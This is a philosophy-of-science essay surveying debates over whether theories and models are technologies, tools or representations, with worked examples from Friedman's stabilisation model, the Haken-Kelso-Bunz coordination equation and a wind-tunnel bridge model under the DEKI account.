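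The philosopher Sergio Martínez describes science in general as evolving technologies of cognition. Feynman diagrams, for example, evolved as each group of students adapted them to its own problems, and students at Cornell came to draw them differently from students at Columbia or Rochester. However, physicists can change how they draw a diagram without changing what they believe about electrons.

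Marcin Miłkowski, in *Cognitive Artifacts and Their Virtues in Scientific Practice*, offers a version of this view that better accounts for truth. Donald Norman defines a cognitive artifact as something that keeps, displays or processes information in order to represent something, and that affects how well people think. A nautical chart is one example. Miłkowski also counts theories, models and single hypotheses. Since cognitive artifacts represent things by definition, they can be tools and also be accurate or inaccurate. The view also explains why a representation's form matters, as it does in the number game that can be recast as noughts and crosses. Greek geometers relied on lettered diagrams and a formulaic language for proofs, and anyone who had learned both could reproduce a result.

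Miłkowski's view makes it hard to say which artifact a theory is. When physicists discuss Newton's mechanics, they usually mean something that many books share, rather than the first edition of his book, which relied mostly on geometric diagrams. Miłkowski therefore identifies a theory by its content, the conditions that would have to hold for the artifact to be correct. On this account, the printed pages and the equations on the blackboard are clearly artifacts, but the theory is the content they share, and it is much less clear that this content is also an artifact.

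### An analogy without identity

De Jong and De Haro (2025) make a more cautious proposal in *Technological Understanding*. They defend an analogy between theories and technological artifacts but deny that the two are the same kind of thing. They start from the philosopher Henk de Regt's view that scientific understanding is the ability to use a theory to explain a phenomenon. De Regt holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. De Jong and De Haro's parallel test for artifacts is whether a person can foresee roughly what a device will do without operating it. A radiologist, for example, can tell how changing an MRI scanner's settings will change the image, but most patients could not. The Cambridge mathematician of 1917 would likewise have failed de Regt's test for general relativity.

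Theories and artifacts both take skill to use, and both connect phenomena with human aims. But people use a theory to explain why something happens, and an artifact to solve a practical problem. A physicist derives the phenomenon from the theory, while an engineer produces it with a physical structure. De Jong and De Haro define an artifact as a structure together with the phenomenon it produces and a direct aim, and it is hard to say what a theory's physical structure would be.

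Finally, a designer can choose which phenomenon to use. A team that wants pictures of the inside of the body can use ultrasound instead of magnetic resonance, but a physicist who wants to know why some metals lose all electrical resistance in the cold cannot switch to a phenomenon that is easier to explain. This seems to be the most important difference. The difference in aims is less sharp than it looks, because telescopes and particle accelerators are artifacts that people use to gain knowledge, as de Jong and De Haro acknowledge.

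They present the analogy as an aid to developing their own concept, not as evidence. That is wise, because their definition of "use" is broad enough to cover operating a machine, thinking with a theory, and also using proverbs and rumours.

### Theories and the techniques for using them

Kaiser goes further in his book on the diagrams, *Drawing Theories Apart*, arguing that historians won't find "theories" in physicists' textbooks and journals, and that historians have imposed the category for convenience. The philosopher Chris Smeenk, in *Tools without Theories*, admires the book but compares this argument to a tour of Gaudí's workshop in which the guide concludes that the Sagrada Família doesn't exist.

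Smeenk thinks Kaiser is wrong to look for theories among techniques of calculation, because a theory is defined by its empirical content. If gravity fell off with the cube of the distance instead of the square, a physicist could work out the consequences with exactly the same techniques, but the theory would be different. Conversely, mathematicians did not create a new theory when they first applied partial differential equations to Newton's theory of gravity.

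Kaiser's own material supports Smeenk here. Dyson proved that three ways of calculating were equivalent, so physicists took them to be three methods for one theory. Mathematical tools used in the theory of the ether stayed in use after physicists abandoned it, so they can't be identical with that theory.

Kaiser could reply that the content was never as settled as this suggests. Galison and Warwick describe another study, in which Kaiser found that when general relativity returned to physics courses in the 1960s, textbook writers gave different accounts of it, each based on the mathematics the writer knew best. But a theory can have unclear or disputed content without being a set of techniques, just as a treaty is distinct from the arguments over what it requires. Smeenk's "empirical content" may be too narrow, because two theories could agree on every observation and still differ about unobserved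 things. Widening it to include claims about those things wouldn't make calculating methods part of the theory.

The diagrams would threaten this separation if physicists needed them. Smeenk compares this possibility to Euclid's geometry, where some proofs rely on the figure to show that two lines cross, because nothing in the text guarantees it. Dyson thought Feynman's diagrams added nothing to the mathematics, while Feynman and several later physicists thought the diagrams came first. Smeenk leaves the question open because it is hard to isolate what the diagrams contribute. For QED, though, Schwinger's and Tomonaga's methods are good evidence for Dyson's view.

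The history therefore shows that theorists use technologies, that they learn them by practice and mostly from other people, and that the tools they have affect which problems they take up. It does not show that theories themselves are technologies. A theory may still be a technology in the sense that a tide table is, because people made it and find it useful, but that argument does not depend on Kaiser's archival research.

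### If there are no theories

Steven French rejects an assumption that both sides share. In *Are There No Things That Are Scientific Theories?*, French and Vickers (2011) begin with three statements that each look right but cannot all be true: scientists create theories, theories are abstract objects, and nobody can create an abstract object.

It seems strange to say that scientists discover theories rather than create them. Somebody once proposed that electrons travel round the nucleus in hexagons, and it is hard to believe that this theory already existed before anyone thought of it. It is also hard to deny that theories are abstract, because they would then have to be something concrete, such as marks on paper, thoughts or activities. If quantum mechanics were a thought in a physicist's head, there would be a separate quantum mechanics for every physicist. If it were the activity of writing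 papers and running experiments, we would have to specify which ones. French and Vickers add that scientists work on a theory much as an orchestra performs a symphony, which is distinct from any performance of it.

The remaining option is that people can create abstract objects. The philosopher Amie Thomasson takes this view of artworks, which she calls abstract artifacts. They have no location, but they come into existence at some date and would cease to exist if every copy and memory of them disappeared. Someone who thinks theories are artifacts could say the same of them. French and Vickers object that this view adds a new category of thing to the world, and that nobody has explained how a scientist's intentions could create one. The objection has some force, but it would apply equally to laws, which parliaments make and repeal even though they have no location.

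French and Vickers prefer to conclude that there are no such things as theories. The statement that quantum mechanics is successful can still be true, but something other than a theory makes it true, just as some philosophers hold that particles in a certain arrangement make it true that there is a statue. French later proposed that scientists' practices make such statements true. On his account, experiments make it true that quantum mechanics is successful, and the way physicists manipulate symbols makes it true that the theory is elegant. He does not mean that theories consist of practices, and he does not deny that electrons exist.

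If French is right, then strictly speaking no theory is a technology, because there are no theories. Everything in Kaiser's history would still hold, including the shared office and the letters about wrong answers. In everyday speech, "theories are technologies" could even be true, if the right practices made it so. This helps the historians less than it might seem, because those practices must include more than calculation. Physicists could use the same methods for a force that falls off with the square of the distance and for one that falls off with the cube. With the cube, a planet knocked slightly off a circular orbit would spiral into the sun or away from it. To explain why these are two theories in the everyday sense, French has to include physicists' claims about the planets and their checks on where the planets go, as well as their methods of calculation.

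## Whether a model can teach without representing anything

French needed physicists' claims about the planets as well as their methods of calculation to tell one theory of gravity from another. Most philosophers similarly think that models teach us about the world by representing it, a view called representationalism. On this view, people can learn about an economy from the Phillips machine because the machine represents an economy. "It's through these representations that we learn about the world," according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016). In *Representationalism is a dead end* (2018), Guilherme Sanches de Oliveira argues that representationalism fails and that nobody needs it.

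Sanches de Oliveira thinks representationalism fails because every account of representation creates a tension between what representationalists say models are and why they say people learn from them. Knuuttila's dilemma about shared structure and users' choices illustrates the problem. The claim that nobody needs representationalism depends on there being a good alternative. Sanches de Oliveira has since sketched an alternative, radical artifactualism, which treats models as tools and leaves representation out.

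### Hybrids and radicals

Sanches de Oliveira divides representationalism into three assumptions and gives artifactualism a matching set.

| | Representationalism | Artifactualism |
|---|---|---|
| What models are | Representations of a target system | Tools, instruments or other artifacts |
| Why people learn from them | Models represent their targets | Handling models supports people's inquiries and other activities |
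| How philosophers should study them | With concepts that suit representations | With concepts that suit tools and the people who use them |

A philosopher can hold that models are both artifacts and representations, as a road map is. Sanches de Oliveira calls this combination hybrid artifactualism and considers it coherent. He objects only to the assumption that artifactualists have to combine the two. His own view is radical because he also claims that thinking of models as tools is enough, without treating them as representations.

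Sanches de Oliveira counts all the earlier tool accounts as hybrids, which treat models as both tools and representations. Morrison and Morgan are the easiest to classify, because they say outright that a model, unlike a hammer, can teach us about a thing because it represents that thing. Knuuttila criticises philosophers for studying an abstract relation between model and target, but she then directs them to the modes and media scientists use to represent. Currie denies that every model represents something that already exists, but he describes models in terms of a vehicle and its content. Sanches de Oliveira thinks this distinction only makes sense for representations, such as a word that someone can write or say. In his view, the distinction implies that even a designer's model of an unbuilt kayak represents a kayak that may exist one day.

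### Learning from a hammer

The positive account starts with a warning from archaeology. Someone who digs up pottery covered in squiggles is likely to wonder what the squiggles stand for. The archaeologist Lambros Malafouris thinks this is often the wrong question, and calls the mistake the fallacy of the linguistic sign. Unlike the word "vase," a vase doesn't refer to anything, and to understand one we should ask what people did with it. Sanches de Oliveira wants philosophers to approach models in the same way.

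One objection is that scientists, unlike ancient potters, can tell us what they are doing, and they constantly describe their models as models of something. He replies that skilled people are often bad at describing their own skills. A footballer can talk for hours about free kicks without conveying how to take one. In experiments, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall misled people about what they had chosen, and people gave reasons for choices they had never made. Scientists may talk about representing because their colleagues or philosophers do. This is a fair reason to be cautious about relying on what scientists say, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

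Sanches de Oliveira then challenges Morrison and Morgan's contrast between models and simple tools. Someone who hangs a picture learns about nails and plaster as well as hammers, and may learn where a water pipe is by hitting it, even though the hammer doesn't represent the pipe. He finds support in Martin Heidegger, who held that a tool makes sense only in relation to its users, their work and their other tools, just as a football makes sense only in relation to things like boots and goalposts. John Dewey similarly wrote that a spear suggests a feast, by way of the hunt. On both views a tool has a kind of meaning, but it can't be true or false because it doesn't describe anything.

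A hammer touches the wall, but the Phillips machine isn't connected to any economy. Sanches de Oliveira therefore needs another link between the machine and the economy, and he proposes action-relevant similarity. A butter knife can stand in for a screwdriver because people can do the same thing with either. In the same way, he suggests, changing the flow of water in the machine is similar to changing taxes or investment, and practice with the machine affects how people think about the economy and what they do to it. He sees learning as a change in the person, and he dislikes the picture of a scientist extracting information from a model.

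He also redefines abstraction and idealization. He compares abstraction to using a stone as a hammer, since the stone has only the few features that hammering requires. He compares idealization to adding a handle and a claw to a prehistoric hammerstone. These additions make the tool less like the original and better at its job, but they don't make it a false hammerstone.

This approach easily handles models that have many uses. Researchers have used the Khepera, a small robot, to study cooperation among ants and how crickets move towards sounds. If the robot is by definition a representation, it is hard to say whether it already represented crickets when people had only used it to study ants. Sanches de Oliveira can say that researchers found a new use for an old tool. But a representationalist who thinks that users decide what a model represents can answer just as easily that the new users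 gave the robot a new target.

The comparison with the butter knife is less convincing. A butter knife and a screwdriver can turn the same screw, but opening a valve on the Phillips machine doesn't change real taxes. Opening the valve is similar to raising taxes only after somebody has paired the valve with a tax rate and litres with pounds. A radical has to explain what this pairing is, if it isn't representation.

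### Success without accuracy

Philosophers often ask how a model with false assumptions can succeed, as when economists predict a market by assuming that people always maximise their own expected benefit. Isaac (2013), in *Modeling without Representation*, thinks this is puzzling only if we assume that success in science depends on successful representation. If a model is meant to generate a testable prediction or help with a policy decision, we can judge it by whether it does so.

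His main example is a model that the economist Milton Friedman published in 1951. Governments wanted to smooth out booms and slumps by spending more in bad times and less in good ones. Friedman asked when this would make things worse. He let *X* be the income a country would have without the policy, *Y* the effect of the policy, and *Z* = *X* + *Y* the total. If σ measures how much each quantity fluctuates, and *r* is the correlation between *X* and *Y*, then

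σ_Z² = σ_X² + σ_Y² + 2*r*σ_Xσ_Y.

The policy reduces the fluctuations only if σ_Z² is smaller than σ_X², which requires

*r* < −σ_Y/(2σ_X).

Suppose the policy's effects fluctuate as much as income does. The correlation then has to be below −0.5 to reduce the variance of income. At −0.4, the policy would increase the variance by 20 per cent, even though the government's spending usually pushes in the right direction. The government would do better to act less forcefully, since the same policy at 0.4 times the size would reduce the variance by 16 per cent.

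Income depends on more than these two things, but Isaac thinks this doesn't matter. Friedman's aim was to make the idea of a stabilising policy precise, and he succeeded if his version matched the problem as policymakers saw it. Later economists added the policymakers' uncertainty and aversion to risk to the model. Isaac argues that these additions would make no sense if the model were meant to represent fluctuations in income, because aversion to risk is a property of the policymakers.

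Isaac does not apply this to models that people offer as explanations, because an explanation can be incorrect. He also accepts that representation matters when someone applies a model to data. When the economists Benjamin Friedman and Kenneth Kuttner later used Milton Friedman's model to examine American monetary policy, they had to decide which measured quantities the variables stood for. The model failed to explain the data because an earlier relationship between prices and the money supply no longer held.

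Isaac is also willing to combine his view with realism about theories. He thinks a successful model with apparently false assumptions should sometimes make us doubt what we thought we knew. Many of Newton's contemporaries were sure that bodies could not act on each other at a distance, but that certainty did not last because his theory of gravity worked so well.

This is a good argument against demanding accuracy from every model, but it supports the radical less than it seems to. Isaac uses "representation" for the relationship between a model's assumptions and the world. He shows that a model can succeed when that relationship is poor, but not that it can succeed when nobody takes its symbols to stand for anything. An official who thought that *Y* was rainfall could do all of Friedman's algebra correctly and learn nothing about employment policy. Sartori complains that people in this debate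 mean very different things by "representation". Assumptions that fit the world are one meaning and symbols that stand for something are another, and a radical has to do without both.

### Two fingers and an equation

Sanches de Oliveira's examples include an equation that makes a good test, because researchers have used it to make predictions and then checked them. In the experiment behind it, people wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and then speed up. At some point their fingers switch involuntarily to moving towards and away from each other. People who start with this mirror-image pattern can keep it up at any speed, and people who have switched don't switch back when they slow down. Kelso (2021), in *Unifying Large- and Small-Scale Theories of Coordination*, recalls that the idea came from ponies, which change gait abruptly from a trot to a gallop.

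Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A theoretical model of phase transitions in human hand movements*, described the switch mathematically. Their equation concerns the relative phase φ, which is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. In the mirror-image pattern, called in-phase, φ is 0. In the parallel pattern, called anti-phase, the fingers are half a cycle apart and φ is π. The equation is

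dφ/d*t* = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ,

where *a* and *b* are positive and *b*/*a* falls as the fingers speed up.

Both sines are zero when φ is 0 or π, so either pattern will continue if nothing disturbs it. To find out what a small disturbance does to the anti-phase pattern, let φ = π + ε. For small ε, sin(π + ε) is about −ε and sin(2π + 2ε) is about 2ε, so

dε/d*t* ≈ (*a* − 4*b*)ε.

The disturbance dies away if 4*b* is greater than *a*, but if 4*b* is less than *a*, it grows and the fingers leave the pattern. Anti-phase movement is therefore stable only when *b*/*a* is above 1/4. Near φ = 0, a disturbance shrinks at the rate *a* + 4*b*, so in-phase movement is stable at every speed.

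Haken, Kelso and Bunz designed the equation to produce this switch, so the switch itself is not much evidence for it. Fuchs and Kelso (2009) make the same point in *Movement Coordination* and put more weight on the equation's other implications. A disturbance to the anti-phase pattern takes a time of 1/(4*b* − *a*) to shrink to a little over a third of its size. If *a* is 1 per second, that is one second when *b* is 0.5, five seconds when it is 0.3, and 25 seconds when it is 0.26. As people approach the critical speed, their fingers should therefore recover more slowly from a nudge. Random wobbles should also get larger, because each one takes longer to die away.

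Experimenters could test for these warning signs even though they could not measure *b*/*a* directly. They nudged people's fingers while they moved at different speeds, timed the recovery, and measured how much the relative phase varied. Zanone and Kelso (1992), in *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, report that recovery times and fluctuations both grew around the switch, as predicted. This is fairly strong evidence, because a rival theory, in which the brain stores a separate program for each pattern and changes programs at a certain speed, gives no obvious reason to expect a slower recovery before the switch.

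Kelso, Scholz and Schoner (1988), in *Dynamics governs switching among patterns of coordination in biological movement*, then studied deliberate switches. Four people wagged their fingers in time with a metronome for ten cycles and without it for ten more, then changed pattern when they heard a tone. The experimenters tracked infrared lights attached to the fingers and calculated the relative phase. They took *a* and *b* from earlier experiments and added a term to the equation that pulled φ towards the intended pattern. The equation gave average switching times of 0.41 seconds to in-phase and 0.85 seconds to anti-phase. The volunteers also took about twice as long to switch to anti-phase. The experimenters had chosen the strength of the pull to get the times roughly right, so the match in overall speed means little, but the equation also predicted which switch would be slower.

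### Whether φ has to stand for anything

The experimenters could hardly have done any of this without taking φ to stand for the relative phase of the fingers. They could have measured the height of the knuckles or the width of each swing, but neither would have tested the prediction about φ. Kelso and his co-authors describe finding the right variable as "crucial in establishing a theory-experiment relation". Kelso et al. (1992) add that in living systems, unlike many physical and chemical ones, researchers have to discover which quantities matter. The footballers don't help the radical's case here, because choosing what to measure is part of scientists' practice, not just of how they talk about it.

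Researchers also relied on what the symbols stood for when they later changed the equation. An arm and a leg naturally swing at different frequencies, so researchers who wanted to study them together added the difference between those frequencies, δω, to the right-hand side. The new equation implies that limbs moving nearly in-phase will settle slightly out of step, at a φ of about δω/(*a* + 4*b*), and Fuchs and Kelso report that experimental results matched this prediction. Researchers have since applied the equation to a limb and a metronome, and to two people watching each other. In each case someone had to decide which two rhythms to compare using φ, even though Kelso concludes that the law doesn't depend on any particular material.

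A radical could reply that the experimenters needed only a rule for matching measurements to symbols, and that following a rule is a practical skill. A laboratory assistant could indeed follow it without knowing what φ meant, but whoever wrote the rule had to know which measurement would test the equation.

The radical has a better answer in a device that runs the equation. In *Virtual Partner Interaction (VPI)*, Kelso, de Guzman and colleagues (2009) had people coordinate their hand movements with a hand on a screen, which a computer moved according to the Haken-Kelso-Bunz equations. *Interactive Psychometrics for Autism With the Human Dynamic Clamp* describes a later version in which a sensor on the participant's finger sends its movements to a program, which calculates the response of the partner's finger in real time. Participants can learn to keep time with this partner by practising,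 without having heard of relative phase. The researchers also saw several kinds of behaviour that nobody had observed before. Even the connection between finger and program is physical, like the connection between a thermostat and a boiler, and it works whether or not anyone interprets it.

This answer works for the participants, and for much of what the researchers learned about how people behave with the program, but not for everything the researchers wanted to know. They describe the device as a surrogate for coordination between people, and to draw conclusions about two people from one person and a computer, they have to treat the computer as standing in for the second person. Mathematicians face a similar limit. Cass and Hogan (2021), in *Two dimensionless parameters and a mechanical analogue for the HKB model*, found that the equations can behave in ways that no experiment has yet shown.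 They could discover this from the mathematics alone, but their claim that some of the behaviour occurs at biologically relevant settings requires an idea of what the settings correspond to in a body.

Failed predictions are also a problem for the radical. When a butter knife slips, the screw stays where it is, but as Isaac points out, a wrong prediction can be valuable. Astronomers used Newton's theory to calculate how Mercury's orbit should shift over time, and the small error later became evidence for general relativity. They could learn from the error only because the calculation was about Mercury.

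Sanches de Oliveira could grant all this and still deny that representation explains why the finger experiments succeeded. Anyone can declare that φ stands for the relative phase of two fingers, or for anything else, but the declaration doesn't make the predictions come true. They came true because fingers recover from disturbances in much the way φ does in the equation. This argument seems right, and it is a good reason to reject the idea that representing a target is enough to teach people about it. But the similarity is between φ and one particular measurement, so the experimenters could not have used it without deciding what φ stood for.

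None of this requires models to be representations by definition. A person can use the equation to represent fingers at one time and to drive a virtual hand at another, and Martín-Villuendas (2025), in *The unfeasibility of onto-representationalism*, argues that the definition is unworkable anyway. People can also accept that models represent and still compare them with tools. Zamora Bonilla, in *Models, representation, and idealization*, calls models "inferential prostheses", devices that help people reason as an artificial leg helps them walk, and defends, against Sanches de Oliveira, the view that models represent the world.

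## The case for models as representations

Nobody could have tested the finger-wagging equation without deciding what φ stood for. But it takes very little to make one thing stand for another. The philosophers Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, hold that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if somebody stipulates that it does. Nobody would learn anything about Madagascar from the salt shaker, so anyone who thinks people learn from models because models represent has to explain what else representation involves. Sartori gives the fullest recent answer to the artifactualists.

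Sartori borrows a definition of representationalism from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. On this definition, models succeed partly because they stand in some relation to their targets, the things people study with them. Modellers can aim for this relation, and their colleagues can judge models by it. It has to involve getting the target right, copying its structure, or both. Sartori keeps the part about getting the target right and drops the part about copying. He also denies that every model represents something and that every successful model succeeds by representing.

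### Denotation, exemplification, key and imputation

Sartori builds on the DEKI account, which Frigg and Nguyen (2018) illustrated with the Phillips machine in *The turn of the valve*. The account draws on work on pictures by Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin, who distinguished what a picture is of from what it shows. A caricature of Churchill as a bulldog is of Churchill but shows a bulldog. A painting of a unicorn shows a unicorn but is not of anything, because unicorns don't exist.

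In the DEKI account, a model *M* is an object together with an interpretation that gives the object a subject matter *Z*. Pipes and tanks become a model when somebody interprets them as the parts of an economy, even if that person has no particular economy in mind. The model represents a target *T* if and only if it meets four conditions, whose initials give the account its name.

- Denotation: *M* refers to *T*, as a name refers to its bearer.
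- Exemplification: *M* has certain properties, *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, and draws attention to them. A swatch in a curtain shop exemplifies its colour and its fabric. It doesn't exemplify having come to the shop by boat, though it may have that property too.
- Key: a rule converts *P*₁ to *P*ₙ into a second set of properties, *Q*₁ to *Q*ₙ, which may or may not be the same as the first.
- Imputation: the model's users attribute *Q*₁ to *Q*ₙ to *T*.

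A model can represent its target even if its users are wrong about the target. Sartori adds that *M* represents *T* accurately, regarding properties *Q*₁ to *Q*ₙ, if it meets the four conditions with a proper key and *T* has those properties. If someone reads a treasure map correctly and digs where it indicates, but there is no treasure, the map was a bad one, though it was still a map of the island.

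### A bridge in a wind tunnel

Suppose engineers want to know how a long suspension bridge will behave in a storm, and put a 1:100 model of it in a wind tunnel. They interpret a slender beam as the deck, wires as the cables and the air from a fan as the wind. The model denotes the bridge because they use it to refer to the bridge. It exemplifies how far and how often its deck sways, and the wind speed at which the deck begins to twist violently. The engineers can't impute these figures to the bridge unchanged, just as a shipbuilder can't find a ship's drag by multiplying the drag on a 1:100 model by a hundred.

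Lengths are easy to convert, but wind speeds are not. A suspension bridge gets much of its stiffness from the weight on its cables, so the engineers need to keep the effects of wind and gravity in the same proportion at both scales. Lecture slides from Seoul National University explain how to do this by keeping the Froude number the same. The Froude number can be written as

*U*²/(*gD*),

where *U* is the wind speed, *D* is a length such as the width of the deck, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Gravity is just as strong in the tunnel as outside. If *D* is 100 times smaller, *U*² also has to be 100 times smaller, which makes *U* 10 times smaller. Time is length divided by speed, so everything on the model happens 10 times faster. The rest of the key follows in the same way.

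| Property | On the model | Multiply by | On the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways movement of the deck | 2 cm | 100 | 2 m |
| Twist of the deck | 3° | 1 | 3° |
| Wind speed | 8 m/s | 10 | 80 m/s |
| Length of a gust | 1 s | 10 | 10 s |
| Frequency of swaying | 0.5 per second | 1/10 | 0.05 per second |
| Mass per metre of deck | 3 kg | 100² | 30 tonnes |

The engineers also need the key to build the model. The model's deck has to be 100⁵, or ten billion, times less stiff against bending than the real one. A beam's bending stiffness depends on the fourth power of its size, so a perfect steel miniature would be only 100⁴ times less stiff than the bridge. It would therefore be a hundred times too stiff and vibrate about ten times too fast. A model with a thin metal spine inside a light shell can give much better results, although it is less like the bridge. This illustrates why Sartori thinks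 accuracy doesn't require copying.

If the model begins to twist violently at 9 metres per second, the engineers attribute a critical wind speed of 90 metres per second to the bridge. The model is accurate on this point if the bridge would start twisting at that speed, even if the model is wrong in other respects.

Sartori distinguishes two ways such an inference can be correct. It is internally correct if the engineers have interpreted the model properly and applied the key without mistakes. It is externally correct if the bridge behaves as they say, which they can't establish from the model alone. The key in the table, for instance, leaves out the air's viscosity. The Reynolds number, which compares the air's momentum with its viscosity, is a thousand times smaller in the tunnel. The engineers have to know from theory or other experiments that this makes little difference to a deck of that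 shape.

Keys can also correct for idealization. Sartori's example is a child on a swing, modelled as a pendulum without friction. In the model, a swing with two-metre ropes takes about 2.8 seconds to go back and forth, and it never stops. A sensible key keeps roughly the same 2.8 seconds but replaces the endless motion with a gradual loss of height. Again, people can choose this key only because they already know something about friction.

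### Models without a target

Sartori lists five challenges from artifactualists and treats two as serious. One is that scientists learn from models that don't represent anything. Downes (2011), in *Scientific Models*, gives the example of R. A. Fisher's model of a species with three sexes, which Fisher used to explore population genetics, not to describe any real organism.

Sartori accepts that there are models like this. He even rejects Frigg and Nguyen's 2017 claim that we have to understand how models represent to understand how they help us learn about the world. This concession weakens his account less than it might seem to, because his definition of a model doesn't mention a target. Fisher's model has an interpretation and exemplifies properties of an imaginary population, but it doesn't denote anything, and nobody imputes its properties to a real species. The toy models that helped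 physicists work towards the modern theory of the strong nuclear force are similar. People can learn from these models how certain assumptions fit together, and often keep some of the exemplified properties when they later build a model of something real.

Some other examples turn out to be representations. Biologists who use water fleas to detect pollution have a key that converts a flea's condition into a level of toxicity, which they impute to the water. The flea therefore represents the pond, although artifactualists might say it is only a detector. Litmus paper works in the same way, even though the colour red isn't similar to acidity in any interesting respect. Sartori thinks measuring instruments and models both represent, but differ in how people justify the conclusions they draw from them. This fits well with Boge's contrast between thermometers and simulations.

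Knuuttila raises a harder case. Milton Friedman and his colleagues had explained certain cycles in money and inflation by assuming that monetary policy was the cause. In 1970 the economist James Tobin produced the same pattern from a model with different, Keynesian assumptions, which showed that the pattern alone couldn't prove Friedman right. Knuuttila thinks Tobin's model had no real target and demonstrated a possibility. Sartori responds that the possibility is about real economies. The key converts "this happens in the model" into "this could happen in an actual economy, under certain conditions", which people can then impute to an economy.

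This seems right about Tobin, whose model would not have counted against Friedman's if it were about something else. But a key that only adds "could" to every result would make almost any consistent model a representation of almost anything. The claim doesn't have much content unless someone says what the conditions are and gives some reason to think a real economy could meet them.

Sartori also discusses biologists who work out a technique for altering genes in fruit flies and then use it on mice. He agrees that the flies don't represent the mice here, just as someone who practises hammering on tables before moving on to chairs doesn't treat the tables as representing chairs. He adds that representation remains important because the biologists still need to assume that flies and mice match in the relevant respects. However, people can believe this without using either animal to represent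 the other, so the case may favour the artifactualists more than Sartori allows.

Sartori's most surprising claim is that a design model doesn't represent anything, because nothing can denote what doesn't exist. For example, Japanese engineers designing the Akashi Kaikyo Bridge built a 1:100 model and tested it repeatedly in a large wind tunnel, according to Roads & Bridges' *Akashi Kaikyo Bridge*. The model was 40 metres long, the James Dyson Foundation notes, and the bridge had to withstand winds of 80 metres per second. In Sartori's view, the model couldn't represent the bridge before it was built, and its key provided instructions for building rather than claims about a target. Once the bridge was up, people could use the same model to represent it.

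It is odd that the model would begin to represent the bridge only when it opens, since the engineers may have been making the same calculations all along. They were presumably trying to find out how a particular bridge would behave, and their conclusions could be right or wrong. A representationalist could avoid this result by allowing people to refer to things they intend to build, as parents refer to a baby by name before it is born, or by not requiring denotation at all.

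### Whether representation explains anything

The other serious challenge, which Knuuttila and Sanches de Oliveira both raise, is that representation doesn't help explain why people learn from models. Bad models also represent their targets, so representing a target can't be what makes a model good.

Sartori agrees that representing a target doesn't guarantee success, and that no general theory can say why models' results turn out to be true. But he replies that the DEKI account leaves much less to the users than Knuuttila suggests. A model can only exemplify properties it has, so the engineers can't make the deck twist at 9 metres per second by wanting it to. What counts as a good interpretation or key depends on a whole field's knowledge, not on one person's wishes. Whether the bridge has the properties they impute to it depends on the bridge. Similarly, someone can declare that a pencil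 is a model of the universe, but the model's accuracy doesn't depend on what they declare.

He also thinks the four conditions help people work out why a model succeeded or failed. If the bridge starts twisting at a lower wind speed than the engineers predicted, they may have built the model too stiff, so that it exemplified the wrong behaviour. They may have multiplied the wind speed by 100 instead of 10. They may have tested an old version of the design, in which case the model was of a different bridge. Or they may have done everything properly but been wrong about viscosity. Each mistake needs a different remedy, and the engineers can't choose one if all they know is that the tool didn't work.

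By Sartori's definition, a model is accurate about the critical wind speed if the bridge has the critical wind speed that the engineers impute to it. The artifactualists are right that this accuracy doesn't explain why the prediction came true, because saying that the model was accurate about the wind speed only repeats that the prediction came true.

Explaining a model's success by its accuracy isn't empty if the accuracy concerns something other than the successful prediction. The bridge model gave the right critical wind speed because its shape, mass and stiffness were already right, after conversion, and those properties largely determine when a deck starts to twist. A radical artifactualist can accept this but deny that the model represents the bridge, saying only that the two structures behave alike. However, one deck twists at 9 metres per second and the other at 90, so they behave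 alike only if the key is used to convert between the speeds.

The definition of accuracy also depends on what counts as "proper". With a contrived enough key, even the pencil could be an accurate model of the universe, since someone could pair each of its properties with a known fact about galaxies. Jared Millson and Mark Risjord have objected that the DEKI account can't distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. Sartori answers that the justification for the key comes from how people built and interpreted the model, while the justification for believing the result comes from outside the model. This is reasonable, but it makes the account only as informative as the available keys. Engineers can derive their keys from mechanics. Users of the Phillips machine can convert litres into pounds just as easily, but they have no comparable theory showing that a real economy will respond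 to a tax cut as the water does.

Sartori complains in turn that artifactualists have no better explanation. Everyone accepts their claim that people make models to answer questions and support reasoning, but it doesn't distinguish a model that gives a correct answer from one that gives a wrong answer. This criticism is fair to the general claim but less fair to Knuuttila's detailed studies of how people build particular models and check them against other evidence.

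### Revision, independence and materials

The remaining three challenges concern emphasis, and Sartori thinks he can accommodate them. Artifactualists say that representationalists treat models as finished objects and overlook the activity of modelling. He replies that scientists keep revising their interpretations and keys, and that users change too. A beginner looking at a brain scan sees patches of grey and needs practice to see a possible tumour. Modellers may also change their minds about what the target is. He concedes that philosophers have too often studied one model at a time, even though scientists usually combine several models with experiments and theories.

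Artifactualists also stress that models are partly independent of theories and data. The DEKI account is consistent with this, because people can interpret an object using assumptions that come from neither.

Frigg and Nguyen developed their account for material models and only later extended it to equations, which counts against the claim that representationalists ignore what models are made of. Sartori agrees with Knuuttila that scientists often have to find out by experiment what a medium is good for. He disagrees slightly with her view that modellers start from the result they want, because a model may fail to answer the original question but raise a better one.

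These replies mostly show that a representationalist can agree with the artifactualists, not that the DEKI account would have led anyone to notice the same things. The account requires an object, for example, but doesn't explain why a bridge model needs a thin spine or why biologists needed living cells for the repressilator. Sartori more or less admits this when he calls the account skeletal and leaves such details to studies of individual cases.

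### Giere and Suárez

Other philosophers keep the relation between model and target but require less of it. Giere says that scientists use models to represent parts of the world for particular purposes, and he means this literally. In his view, the scientist does the representing, using the model. Models can't represent things just by being similar to them, because everything is similar to everything else in countless ways. Scientists pick out certain similarities and claim that they hold closely enough.

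Giere gives the example of a mass on a spring, with a restoring force *F* = −*kx*, where *x* is the distance from the resting position. If *k* is 100 newtons per metre and the mass is one kilogram, the mass bobs up and down about every 0.63 seconds. So far this is true only of an imaginary spring. Someone who says that a real spring behaves like this one makes a claim that can be tested with a stopwatch. James Watson likewise used a tin and cardboard model to represent the structure of DNA, not its materials. The angles in his model were slightly off, but they were close enough to show a double helix.

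Giere grants that scientists use models for many things besides representing, though he thinks discussions of those other uses often take representation for granted. His account is simpler than DEKI and works well for the spring. It fits litmus paper less well, because litmus paper has a reliable key but no obvious similarity. Similarity in the ordinary sense also gives no reason to make a bridge model ten billion times less stiff than the bridge, though Giere could say that the relevant similarity is in the Froude number.

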